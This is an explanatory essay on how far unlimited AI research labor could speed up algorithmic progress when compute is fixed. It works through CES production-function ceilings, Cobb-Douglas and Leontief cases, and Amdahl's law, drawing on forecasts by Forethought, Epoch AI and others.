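# How much unlimited cognitive labor can speed up AI research when compute is fixed

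## Research as a product of labor and compute

AI companies improve their algorithms using cognitive labor and research compute. Cognitive labor is the thinking, coding and experiment design that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Research compute is the computing power available for running experiments. Copying an AI system takes far less time than building chips and data centers, so a company that automates its researchers could increase its labor enormously while its compute hardly changes. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how much faster a company's algorithms could improve if it gained unlimited AI researchers today but no more chips.

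Much of the interest in this question comes from a feedback loop that forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI systems and more capable ones, and those systems find still better algorithms. The loop might run for a long time if research on a fixed stock of chips can speed up without limit, but if that research has a maximum speed, the loop will reach it.

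### Ideas and test runs

In a hypothetical but typical project, a researcher suspects that a different rule for adjusting a language model's weights would let the model reach the same accuracy with a fifth less training. She works out the rule, writes the code, and trains two small models that differ only in the rule. The model with the new rule does better. That could be due to luck in the random starting weights, so she repeats the comparison from several starting points. The gain could also vanish in bigger models, so she repeats the comparison at larger sizes, with each run using more compute than the last. Then she interprets the results and decides whether to use the rule in the next big training run. Developing the idea, writing the code, designing the tests and interpreting the results are labor, while the test runs need compute because each one trains a model.

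Developing an AI model takes a lot of compute before the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

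If the laboratory had a million AI researchers but the same chips, inventing and coding new training rules would take almost no time. Thousands of candidates would soon be waiting for test runs, because the chips could train no more models at once than before.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, April 2025) presents the worry about fixed compute as an exchange between a sceptic and an advocate. The sceptic argues that machine learning is empirical: nobody can tell in advance what works, experiments take compute, and past some point having more AI systems to code experiments makes no difference. The advocate grants that the laboratory will eventually get everything it can out of its experiments, but expects research to continue at a very fast pace from there. The sceptic replies that once researchers have made the easy discoveries,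 each new one needs more experiments, so a laboratory with fixed compute would slow down even after it had optimized everything. The sceptic thus makes two separate claims, that fixed compute limits the pace of research and that the pace later falls below that limit.

Extra labor still helps when compute is fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that designing and selecting experiments more carefully can substitute for running more of them. A large AI workforce could discard weak ideas before testing them, test on smaller models, stop failing runs early, and rewrite code so that each run wastes less compute. How much this helps depends partly on how much small runs reveal about large ones. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI reported that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute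 to develop and validate. That interpretation is disputable, because an idea can first appear in a tiny model and only later take its modern form at scale.

AI researchers themselves run on chips, so the supply of labor also depends on compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore separate research compute, which runs experiments, from inference compute, which runs the AI researchers. The number of AI researchers is then the quality of the algorithms times inference compute, divided by the compute that one AI researcher needs. This means labor can grow on fixed hardware whenever the algorithms improve. Unlimited labor is an extreme that no laboratory will reach, but it sets an upper bound on what labor alone could do.

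### The production function

Estimating the speedup requires a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. For AI research, the inputs are cognitive labor (L) and research compute (K), and the output is research effort (F), which is roughly how much useful research gets done in a given time.

Two properties of the function matter here. The first is an input's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more compute produces 0.4% more research effort, compute's output elasticity is 0.4.

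An output elasticity describes the effect of a small change in an input. The effect of a large change also depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants to produce the same research at the lowest cost will increase its ratio of compute to labor by a factor of 2^σ. The ratio rises by only 41% if σ is 0.5, but quadruples if σ is 2.

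When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements. Drivers and trucks are strong complements because a firm with ten trucks gains almost nothing from its hundredth driver. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, like two fuels that a power station can burn interchangeably. If research labor grows while compute stays fixed, compute matters more and more to output when the two are complements, and less when they are substitutes.

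The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, CES for short, puts both properties into one expression:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

To get the output Y, which for AI research is F, the formula raises compute and labor each to the power ρ, multiplies them by the weights α and 1 − α respectively, adds the results, and raises the sum to the power 1/ρ. The substitution parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ. It is negative for complements, positive for substitutes, and zero when σ is 1. At zero the formula is undefined, so economists use its limit, the Cobb-Douglas function. Doubling both inputs always doubles the output.

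The weight α is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the units used to measure the inputs. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey, 2019) gives the example of a goldsmith who spends equal sums on gold and skilled labor. If the two are complements with ρ = −1, the weight on gold is 100/101 when gold is measured in grams and 1/10,001 when it is measured in tonnes. Neither is close to gold's share of spending, which is one half. Dividing each input by its amount at a chosen baseline solves this problem. The weight then equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input at the baseline and, for a firm that minimizes its costs, the input's share of cost there.

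For AI research, the natural baseline is today's inputs, so K = 1 means the research compute a laboratory has now, and L = 10 means ten times its present labor. When both inputs are 1, the bracket adds up to 1 for any α and ρ, so Y is also 1. Any other value of Y is therefore the speedup relative to today. With this baseline, the weight α is compute's share, meaning the percentage by which research effort rises when compute increases by 1% from today's mix of compute and labor.

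If α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and compute stays at 1 while labor rises from 1 to 10, the labor term is 10 to the power −0.2, or about 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 shows that ten times the labor yields about 2.8 times the research effort. The table shows the same calculation for other values, always with compute fixed and α = 0.5.

| σ | ρ | 1% more labor | 2× labor | 10× labor | 100× labor |
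|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.005 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.005 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.005 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.005 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

With 1% more labor, the four rows are indistinguishable, and even doubling labor barely separates them. With a hundred times more labor, they differ by a factor of fifteen. This makes σ hard to measure, because the effects of small changes near today's mix of labor and compute depend almost entirely on α, and the large changes that would reveal σ have mostly not happened yet.

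### From factories to AI laboratories

The formula is much older than the dispute about AI. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, credits a 1961 paper on capital and labor by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow with making it popular, and lists earlier uses by Dickinson in 1954 and by Solow and by Swan in 1956. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, uses archives to reconstruct how the 1961 paper came about.

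Economists soon argued about whether σ mattered. As Nerlove recounts, Nelson pointed out in 1965 that σ made almost no difference to postwar growth. Capital had grown only about 3% a year faster than the labor force between 1947 and 1960, and with a gap that small, replacing a σ of 1 with a σ of one half changes predicted growth by about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nerlove answered that σ could matter much more over long periods or when one input grows much faster than the other, and unlimited labor with fixed compute is the most extreme case of the latter.

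Complementarity became central to the debate on automated AI research in early 2025, with Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch AI had earlier judged a software-only takeoff about as likely as not, assuming that researcher effort was the only input. In the new post, Epoch AI called that assumption most likely incorrect. If research needs experiments as well as insight, and the two are complements, then software alone can accelerate research only until compute runs short, after which further acceleration requires more chips.

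Epoch AI reported that, of the software fields it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three to four times a year. This is consistent with experiments driving progress, but as Epoch AI noted, it cannot show whether compute and labor are complements. Epoch AI also pointed out that decades of better programming tools had automated much of the coding in research without dramatically accelerating research. It conceded that this is evidence about how research tasks complement one another, and only indirectly about whether labor and experiments do. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it turned to other industries and cited a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing.

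Davidson's reply put numbers on this argument. Forethought took the CES formula, with L as AI cognitive labor and K as compute, and calculated what happens to Y as L grows without bound. If the two inputs are complements, Y approaches a finite ceiling, about 32 times today's pace when α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2. Davidson was disputing the objection. He thought that ceilings computed from other industries were implausibly low, and that labor probably replaces compute more easily in AI research than machines replace workers in a factory. He also said that, as far as he knew, economists use the CES form more for its convenient mathematics than for any strong empirical support. The form assumes that substitution is equally easy at every mix of inputs, including mixes millions of times more lopsided than today's. Still, his calculation gave both sides something definite to argue over, because the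 values of α and ρ determine the top speed.

### Effort, algorithms and overall progress

A top speed of 32 has to be a top speed of something, and people in this debate move easily between three different quantities.

Forethought took the output of the CES function, Y, directly as the pace of AI software progress. Whitfill and Wu instead treat the output as research effort, F, and model the pace of progress separately. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate θA^φF^λ, where θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, so doubling research effort may less than double the pace. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last, so if a laboratory's research effort levels off, even at a high level, its algorithms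 improve by a smaller percentage each year.

The speed of progress is also different from the total improvement. Epoch AI wrote that a manufacturing-like σ would make a software takeoff fizzle out after less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency, which is a total. Davidson could not tell where that figure came from, and his own reconstruction produced a speed. The two numbers can differ greatly. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, a laboratory working at six times the normal pace gets that threefold gain every two months and passes a tenfold improvement in a little over four months.

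Overall AI progress also depends on hardware. Researchers often measure it by effective compute, which is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the physical compute that runs them. Suppose algorithms and training compute each normally improve threefold a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If the supply of chips then stops growing and AI researchers double the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms improve ninefold a year and effective compute grows at the same rate as before. New algorithms must also be built into trained models before anyone can use them, and an earlier report from Forethought warned that training each new generation of AI could take months.

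## Why unlimited labor gives a finite speedup

Forethought's top speed of 32 follows from the CES formula in a few lines of algebra. Research compute stays at today's level, so K is 1 and the compute term αK^ρ is just α. Research effort is then

F = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When compute and labor are complements, ρ is negative, and a number raised to a negative power is a reciprocal. If ρ is −0.2, for example, L^ρ is 1 divided by L^0.2. This fraction gets smaller as L gets larger, and it falls to zero as L grows without bound. Only compute's weight remains inside the brackets:

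F → [α + (1 − α) × 0]^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ)

This limit is the ceiling, and it is larger than 1 because α is below 1 and the exponent is negative. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the exponent 1/ρ is −5, so the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32. Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), the ceiling can also be written as α^(−σ/(1−σ)). Whitfill and Wu write the function in terms of σ and state the general result that research effort has an upper bound whenever σ is below 1.

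It may seem odd that the labor term disappears when labor is the input that grows. For complements, though, the labor term represents the delay that comes from having too little labor, and more labor removes that delay. This is easiest to see when ρ is −1, because the formula then becomes

1/F = α/K + (1 − α)/L

Suppose a project takes ten days. Researchers spend five days thinking and coding, and then the tests run on the chips for five days. With ten times the labor, the thinking and coding take half a day, so the project takes five and a half days and the laboratory works 1.8 times as fast. With unlimited labor, the thinking and coding take no time, but the tests still take five days. The laboratory therefore works at most twice as fast, which is the ceiling for α = 0.5 and ρ = −1.

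For other negative values of ρ, the two delays don't simply add up, but more labor still shrinks the labor term without changing the compute term. Removing the labor term gives a larger gain when ρ is closer to zero, because abundant labor then also gets more out of the same chips. If ρ were positive, L^ρ would grow with L, the labor term would outgrow the compute term, and the speedup would have no limit.

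The same reasoning applies wherever one input can grow much faster than the others. In *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) model a whole economy with a CES function, where AI grows at the speed of computer science while physical capital and human labor grow more slowly.

### Ceilings at different values of ρ

Forethought calculated the ceiling for several values of ρ, always with α = 0.5. At that weight, the ceiling is 2 raised to the power 1/|ρ|, where |ρ| is ρ without its minus sign. Recalculating the ceilings gives the same figures as Forethought's:

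| ρ | σ | Calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2^1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2^2 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2^2.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2^5 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2^6.67 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 2^10 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | Cobb-Douglas | none |

The ceiling rises steeply as ρ approaches zero, because halving ρ doubles the exponent and so squares the ceiling. The ceiling is 32 at ρ = −0.2, 1,024 at ρ = −0.1, and about a million at ρ = −0.05.

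The corresponding values of σ are close together. An economist who measured σ as 0.87 ± 0.04 could not tell a ceiling of 32 from one of 1,024. Economists can therefore use measurements of σ to distinguish low ceilings from high ones, but not to estimate a high ceiling precisely.

### How much labor it takes to approach the ceiling

The ceiling describes infinite labor, and a real laboratory would have some finite amount. To find the labor that brings research effort to a fraction f of the ceiling, set F equal to f × α^(1/ρ) and raise both sides to the power ρ:

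f^ρ × α = α + (1 − α)L^ρ

Solving for L gives

L = [(f^ρ − 1)α/(1 − α)]^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5, the factor α/(1 − α) is 1. At ρ = −1, the bracket is 0.5^(−1) − 1 = 1, so L = 1 gives half the ceiling. The laboratory needs no extra labor because today's pace is already half the maximum. At ρ = −0.2, the bracket is 0.5^(−0.2) − 1, or about 0.149. Raising that to the power −5 shows that reaching half the ceiling takes about 14,000 times today's labor.

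The next table shows the labor needed at other values of ρ and the research effort that large but finite increases in labor would produce. All amounts are multiples of today's.

| ρ | Effort with 1,000× labor | Effort with 1,000,000× labor | Labor for half the ceiling | Labor for 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 9 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 340 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 17 | 2,600 |
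| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 14,000 | 230 million |
| −0.15 | 13 | 46 | 2.5 million | 970 billion |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 280 billion | 6 × 10^19 |

If ρ is −0.2, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need the equivalent of 14 million to work at 16 times its present pace. To work at 29 times its present pace, it would need the equivalent of 230 billion, far more than the number of people alive.

A ρ closer to zero raises the ceiling, but it also means that more labor is needed to get near it. To halve the labor term, the laboratory must multiply its labor by 2^(1/|ρ|), which is 2 at ρ = −1, 32 at −0.2 and 1,024 at −0.1. Each doubling of labor helps less than the last. At ρ = −0.2, the first doubling raises research effort by 40%, a doubling from 1,000 times today's labor raises it by 14%, and a doubling from a million times raises it by 4%.

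This means that a high ceiling may not limit a laboratory in practice. The ceilings at ρ = −0.2 and ρ = −0.1 differ by a factor of 32, but with 1,000 times the labor, research runs at 10 times today's pace if ρ = −0.2 and 18 times if ρ = −0.1. Forethought similarly argued that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give much the same predictions until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That somewhat overstates the similarity. With 1,000 times the labor, ρ = 0 already implies 32 times today's pace, about three times what ρ = −0.2 implies, and with 100,000 times the labor the gap is sixteenfold. Low ceilings matter much sooner. In the ten-day project, ten times the labor already brought the laboratory close to its maximum.

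If the ceiling is high, labor may run short before research reaches it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a simulation in which compute for experiments stays constant and cognitive labor grows in proportion to the level of software. An AI workforce that starts out equal to today's human one would then need software 14,000 times better to grow 14,000-fold. At a threefold improvement per year, that is almost nine years of normal progress. A laboratory could get there sooner by working faster or by moving chips from other uses to its AI researchers, but it would spend much of that time well below the ceiling.

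The laboratory might also be unable to use all its labor. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many engineers join the team, productivity will not double within ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or what he calls parallelization technology, which is the means of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results.

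Trammell sees two such limits in AI research. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any single run. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from one another's results. He concludes that a laboratory can productively use only a finite number of researchers at any moment. If that number were 1,000 times today's workforce, a laboratory with ρ = −0.2 would reach at most 10 times today's pace, below its ceiling of 32 times.

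Nobody knows the number, and Trammell says that researchers have barely studied it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. He therefore expects the usable number of researchers to jump when AI takes over research, but to remain finite.

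### Unlimited compute with today's researchers

The CES formula treats its two inputs alike, so the derivation also works the other way round. If labor stays at 1 and compute grows without bound, K^ρ falls to zero and research effort approaches

(1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5, the ceiling on the speedup is the same for unlimited compute as for unlimited labor. At ρ = −0.2, today's researchers could work at most 32 times as fast even with infinitely many chips. They could run any experiment immediately and at full size, but they would still have to think of it, code it and interpret the results. Anyone who uses the formula to argue that compute will hold back AI researchers must also accept that labor would hold back a laboratory with unlimited chips. Critics of the formula have attacked this implication because compute has grown much faster than labor.

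The weights on compute and labor add up to 1, so for a given ρ, one ceiling determines the other. Suppose a forecaster accepts ρ = −0.2 but thinks unlimited labor would speed up research about a thousandfold. That requires α = 0.25, because 0.25^(−5) is 1,024, which leaves labor a weight of 0.75. Unlimited compute would then speed up today's researchers by a factor of only 0.75^(−5), or 4.2. For both ceilings to exceed 1,000, ρ has to be about −0.1 or closer to zero.

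### What the ceiling assumes

The ceiling is 32 if a laboratory's research compute never changes. More generally, the ceiling is α^(1/ρ) × K, where K is research compute, so it rises in proportion to compute. Doubling compute raises the ceiling to 64, and if compute triples every year, so does the ceiling.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, fixes a laboratory's budget rather than its compute. The paper models research in any field as a set of tasks that complement one another, some done by machines and the rest by people, with the laboratory dividing its budget between the two. If machines account for a third of spending and ρ is −1, making them infinitely good at their tasks speeds up progress by a factor of 2.25.

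With a fixed amount of human labor, the CES ceiling in his example would be only 1.5, which is (2/3)^−1. The rest of the gain comes from reallocating the budget. Once the machine tasks cost almost nothing, the laboratory can spend that third of its money on people too, which gives it 1.5 times as much human labor, the scarce input. In AI research the scarce input is compute, and the money to buy more would come from salaries. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, a laboratory that no longer had to pay for labor could double its compute and raise its ceiling from 32 to 64, if it could find enough chips to buy.

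Better algorithms can also make a fixed amount of compute more productive. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out that a CES function is static. It limits what a laboratory can do in one period with a given amount of compute, but does not specify whether accumulated ideas make that compute more productive later. Forethought notes that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If those experiments are as useful as before, K has in effect doubled, and so has the ceiling.

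The gain from better algorithms disappears if experiments have to grow with the largest models. In a second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which are test runs sized at a fixed fraction of the largest current training run. Better algorithms increase the effective compute for research and for the largest training run by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The ceiling then doesn't change until the laboratory gets more research compute or trains smaller models.

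Another assumption is that σ stays constant. According to Forethought, economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas reaching half the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 takes a 14,000-fold increase in labor. If σ changes as labor grows, the ceiling can change substantially. Suppose ρ is −0.2 until labor has grown a hundredfold, when research effort is 6 times today's. If compute and labor then become much stronger complements, with ρ = −1, the ceiling is 8.4. If they become easier to substitute, with ρ = −0.1, it is about 170. Both cases are identical over the first hundredfold increase, so a laboratory could not tell from that data which ceiling it was approaching.

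Substituting labor for compute may get easier, because a laboratory with vast amounts of labor can switch to kinds of research that need more thinking and fewer test runs. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts how quickly AI will automate AI research, leaves out this possibility, which is partly why one of its creators expects slightly faster progress than the model predicts.

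Forethought gives a toy example that it tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Infinitely many AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so simulate test runs without any research compute. With literally infinite labor, then, the speedup would have no ceiling. The example matters little in practice, because simulating a test run this way would take far more chips than running it.

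The formula combines the number of researchers, their speed and their ability into a single quantity, L. As Forethought explains, the ceiling is then the same however many researchers there are, however smart they are and however fast they think. This is most plausible for number and speed. Better researchers also choose better experiments and learn more from each one, so ability might raise the value of every experiment instead of just adding to L. If better judgment doubled what a laboratory learned from each experiment, at every level of labor, its ceiling would double too.

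The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* separates these two kinds of improvement. In the model, automating more coding matters less and less as experiment compute runs short, but better research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, can keep accelerating progress without extra compute. Trammell likewise treats rising intelligence and a growing number of researchers as separate ways for AI to speed up research.

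The labor also has to be unlimited in every kind of cognitive work. Jones calculates the effect of AI becoming infinitely good at only some of the tasks that people now do, again with ρ = −1 and a third of spending on machines. He assumes that AI also improves all the tasks that machines already do. If AI takes over a quarter of people's tasks, progress speeds up at most fourfold for a given budget, and if it takes over 90% of them, at most 225-fold. A laboratory whose AI systems wrote perfect code but left people to decide which experiments to run would therefore be limited by human labor, and this could happen well before it reached the ceiling from compute.

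## Cobb-Douglas, Leontief and other special cases

For a few values of ρ, the CES formula simplifies to other functions, most of which have names. The table lists them from the strongest complements to perfect substitutes, with compute fixed at today's level.

| ρ | σ | Name | Research effort | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0 | Leontief | the smaller of 1 and L | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | Weighted harmonic mean | 1/[α + (1 − α)/L] | 1/α |
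| 0 | 1 | Cobb-Douglas | L^(1 − α) | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | Substitutes | [α + (1 − α)√L]^2 | none |
| 1 | infinite | Perfect substitutes | α + (1 − α)L | none |

### Cobb-Douglas

Putting ρ = 0 into the CES formula gives an exponent of 1/0, so the Cobb-Douglas function has to come from a limit. Taking logarithms brings the exponent down to where it can be handled:

ln F = ln[α + (1 − α)L^ρ] / ρ

When ρ is close to zero, L^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln L. The weights add up to 1, so the bracket is about 1 + (1 − α)ρ ln L. The logarithm of a number close to 1 is roughly its distance from 1, which makes the numerator about (1 − α)ρ ln L. Dividing by ρ leaves

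ln F → (1 − α) ln L, and therefore F → L^(1 − α)

If compute can change too, the same steps give F = K^α × L^(1 − α). The function is named after the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas, who published it in 1928.

In the Cobb-Douglas case with compute fixed, research effort is proportional to L^(1 − α), so it grows without limit as labor increases, but with diminishing returns. With α = 0.5, effort grows as the square root of labor, so a million times the labor gives 1,000 times the effort. Each doubling of labor raises effort by 41%, whereas when labor and compute are complements, each doubling raises it by a smaller percentage than the last.

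The effect of adding labor depends heavily on labor's exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which is about technological research in general, combines cognitive labor with physical labor and capital in a Cobb-Douglas function. It gives cognitive labor an exponent of 0.7, because labor accounts for around 70% of research spending in American data. With that exponent, multiplying cognitive labor by a million would multiply research effort by about 16,000.

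*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that an input's share of payments in a competitive market equals its Cobb-Douglas exponent at every mix of inputs. This is why the exponent can be read off a budget. If AI research were Cobb-Douglas, today's budget would be enough to predict the effect of any increase in labor. For any other ρ, the budget gives only the effect of the next 1% increase in labor, because labor's share changes as labor grows. The share falls toward zero if labor and compute are complements and rises toward one if they are substitutes.

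A Cobb-Douglas laboratory needs some compute, since its research effort is zero when K = 0, but with enough labor it can maintain today's research effort on any amount above zero. With α = 0.5, a thousandth of today's compute and a thousand times today's labor produce exactly today's research effort. With the same α and ρ = −0.2, unlimited labor could make up for a cut to 1/32 of today's compute, but not for a deeper one.

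### Values of ρ just below zero

With α = 0.5, the ceiling on research effort at ρ = −0.01 is 2^100 (about 10^30) times today's level, while Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling. Yet the two functions give nearly the same result at any amount of labor a laboratory might actually have. With a thousand times today's labor, for example, research effort is 30 times today's at ρ = −0.01 and 32 times under Cobb-Douglas.

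For any fixed amount of labor, the ratio of research effort to its Cobb-Douglas value tends to 1 as ρ approaches zero. But for any fixed negative ρ, however close to zero, the ratio tends to 0 as labor grows without limit, because research effort levels off at its ceiling while L^(1 − α) keeps growing. The order of the limits therefore matters, and knowing that ρ is close to zero is not enough to tell whether compute is a bottleneck without also knowing how much labor there will be.

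Keeping one more term in the approximation shows how fast the curves separate. Research effort is roughly the Cobb-Douglas value multiplied by

exp[½ α(1 − α) ρ (ln L)²]

For negative ρ, this factor is below 1 and shrinks with the square of the logarithm of labor. The gap is therefore tiny at first and then widens quickly. Because of the square, if ρ is ten times closer to zero, labor has to grow by only about three times as many orders of magnitude to produce the same gap.

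The exact figures for α = 0.5 are as follows.

| Labor | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.01 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | Cobb-Douglas ÷ (ρ = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 100× | 10 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000× | 32 | 30 | 18 | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| 100,000× | 316 | 268 | 66 | 19.9 | 16 |

An earlier Forethought report on the software intelligence explosion assumed ρ = 0, which Davidson later thought was probably a bit too high. The last column shows that using −0.2 instead matters well before the 100,000-fold increase in labor he named.

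The two functions differ by 14% at 10 times the labor, by a factor of two at about 220 times, and by a factor of three at 1,000 times. His chart plots ρ = −0.01 instead of zero, but that explains little of the difference, since the two values of ρ give results only 6% apart at 1,000 times the labor.

How much a factor of three matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. If the pace of progress rises in proportion to research effort, as Forethought assumes, a laboratory with 1,000 times the labor would complete a year of normal progress in about 12 days under Cobb-Douglas and in five weeks at ρ = −0.2. Either would be a very large acceleration, which supports Davidson's conclusion that a ρ in this range would not block the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

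The gap is much larger when measured by the labor needed for a given speedup. A 20-fold speedup takes about 400 times today's labor under Cobb-Douglas and about 100,000 times at ρ = −0.2. If AI labor grew tenfold every year, that speedup would come after two and a half years under Cobb-Douglas and after five years at ρ = −0.2.

### When labor can replace compute

If σ is above 1, the labor term eventually dwarfs the compute term, and research effort approaches

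F ≈ (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × L

With α = 0.5 and σ = 2, research effort is about a quarter of L when L is large. A million times the labor gives about 250,000 times the research effort, compared with 1,000 times under Cobb-Douglas. Returns diminish at first, but once the labor term dominates, doubling labor nearly doubles research effort.

The stronger growth also matters for the feedback loop in which better algorithms supply more AI labor. Under Cobb-Douglas, Whitfill and Wu find that algorithms improve explosively only if φ + (1 − α)λ > 1, where φ describes how past progress affects later progress, λ allows for duplicated work and α is compute's weight. For substitutes, the condition is φ + λ > 1, because research effort ends up proportional to labor and α drops out. If φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, for example, the sum is 1.2 for substitutes, which is enough for explosive improvement, but only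 0.8 under Cobb-Douglas, which is not enough even though research effort has no ceiling.

More strangely, if labor and compute are substitutes, research needs no compute. Trammell and Korinek note that when ρ is positive, a firm can produce output with none of one input. With α = 0.5 and σ = 2, a laboratory that lost all its research compute would still work at a quarter of its original pace, and quadrupling its staff would restore the original pace. With the same α and σ = 2.58, one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, the laboratory would work at about a third of its original pace with no research compute and its current staff.

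This is hard to believe of AI research, where researchers learn whether a training rule works by training models with it. A σ above 1 could still describe a laboratory with somewhat more labor and somewhat less compute than today. It is much less credible for research with almost no compute, or with millions of times more labor per chip.

### Leontief

At the opposite extreme, the Leontief case, σ is 0 and ρ goes to minus infinity. The exponent 1/ρ then goes to zero, so the ceiling α^(1/ρ) falls to 1. With α = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1, 1.41 at ρ = −2 and 1.07 at ρ = −10. In the limit, research effort equals the smaller of K and L. Both are 1 today, so adding labor while compute stays fixed does not increase research effort.

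Economists call this the Leontief function, after Wassily Leontief, and describe its inputs as perfect complements. Trammell and Korinek give the example of left and right shoes, where a second left shoe is worthless without a second right one. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, when σ = 0, increasing labor without increasing near-frontier experiments leaves research effort unchanged, so algorithms keep improving, but no faster than without the added labor. Whitfill and Wu write that algorithm quality would not grow at all in this case, which does not match their equation.

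A ceiling of 1 assumes that labor and compute are in balance today. In general, the Leontief function is the smaller of aK and bL, where a is the amount of research that one unit of compute can support and b is the amount that one unit of labor can. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 300 experiments a week, but its researchers can prepare only 100. Two thirds of the compute is idle, so tripling labor triples research. After that, the chips are fully used and more labor adds nothing, so the ceiling is a/b, or 3.

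The earlier calculation gave a different ceiling, 1 for every α, because it held α fixed. A laboratory with idle chips gains nothing from more of them, so its α is zero, and α has to shrink as ρ falls for the CES formula to reach this case. At ρ = −10, for example, the same laboratory has α = 1/(1 + 3^10), or about 1/59,000, and α^(−1/10) gives a ceiling of 3. Idle chips are expensive, so a laboratory has good reason to hire more people or rent out the chips before it gets very far out of balance.

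### The harmonic mean and Amdahl's law

At ρ = −1, research effort is a weighted harmonic mean of compute and labor, and with compute at 1 it is

F = 1/[α + (1 − α)/L]

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument behind it in 1967. If a fraction p of a program's running time can be split among N processors and the rest cannot, the program runs faster by a factor of

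S = 1/[(1 − p) + p/N]

The two expressions are identical when L = N and α = 1 − p. Compute's share, α, corresponds to the fraction of the work that extra processors cannot speed up, and the maximum speedup is 1/α. If 90% of a program can be split among processors, 100 of them make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of them can make it more than 10 times as fast.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents. The agents correspond to processors, and routine subtasks are the work that can be divided among them. The novel part of the job cannot be divided because it needs human thought. The scarce input is human labor rather than compute, but the arithmetic is the same.

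Amdahl's law holds the task fixed, but *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites John Gustafson's 1988 observation that people with more processors often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. In the ten-day project, half thinking and half testing, researchers with ten times the labor could keep the old schedule and do ten times as much thinking in the five days set aside for it. The total amount of work would then be 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times what it was before, which matches the CES formula with ρ = 1. But research output would rise 5.5 times only if extra thinking were a perfect substitute for extra tests.

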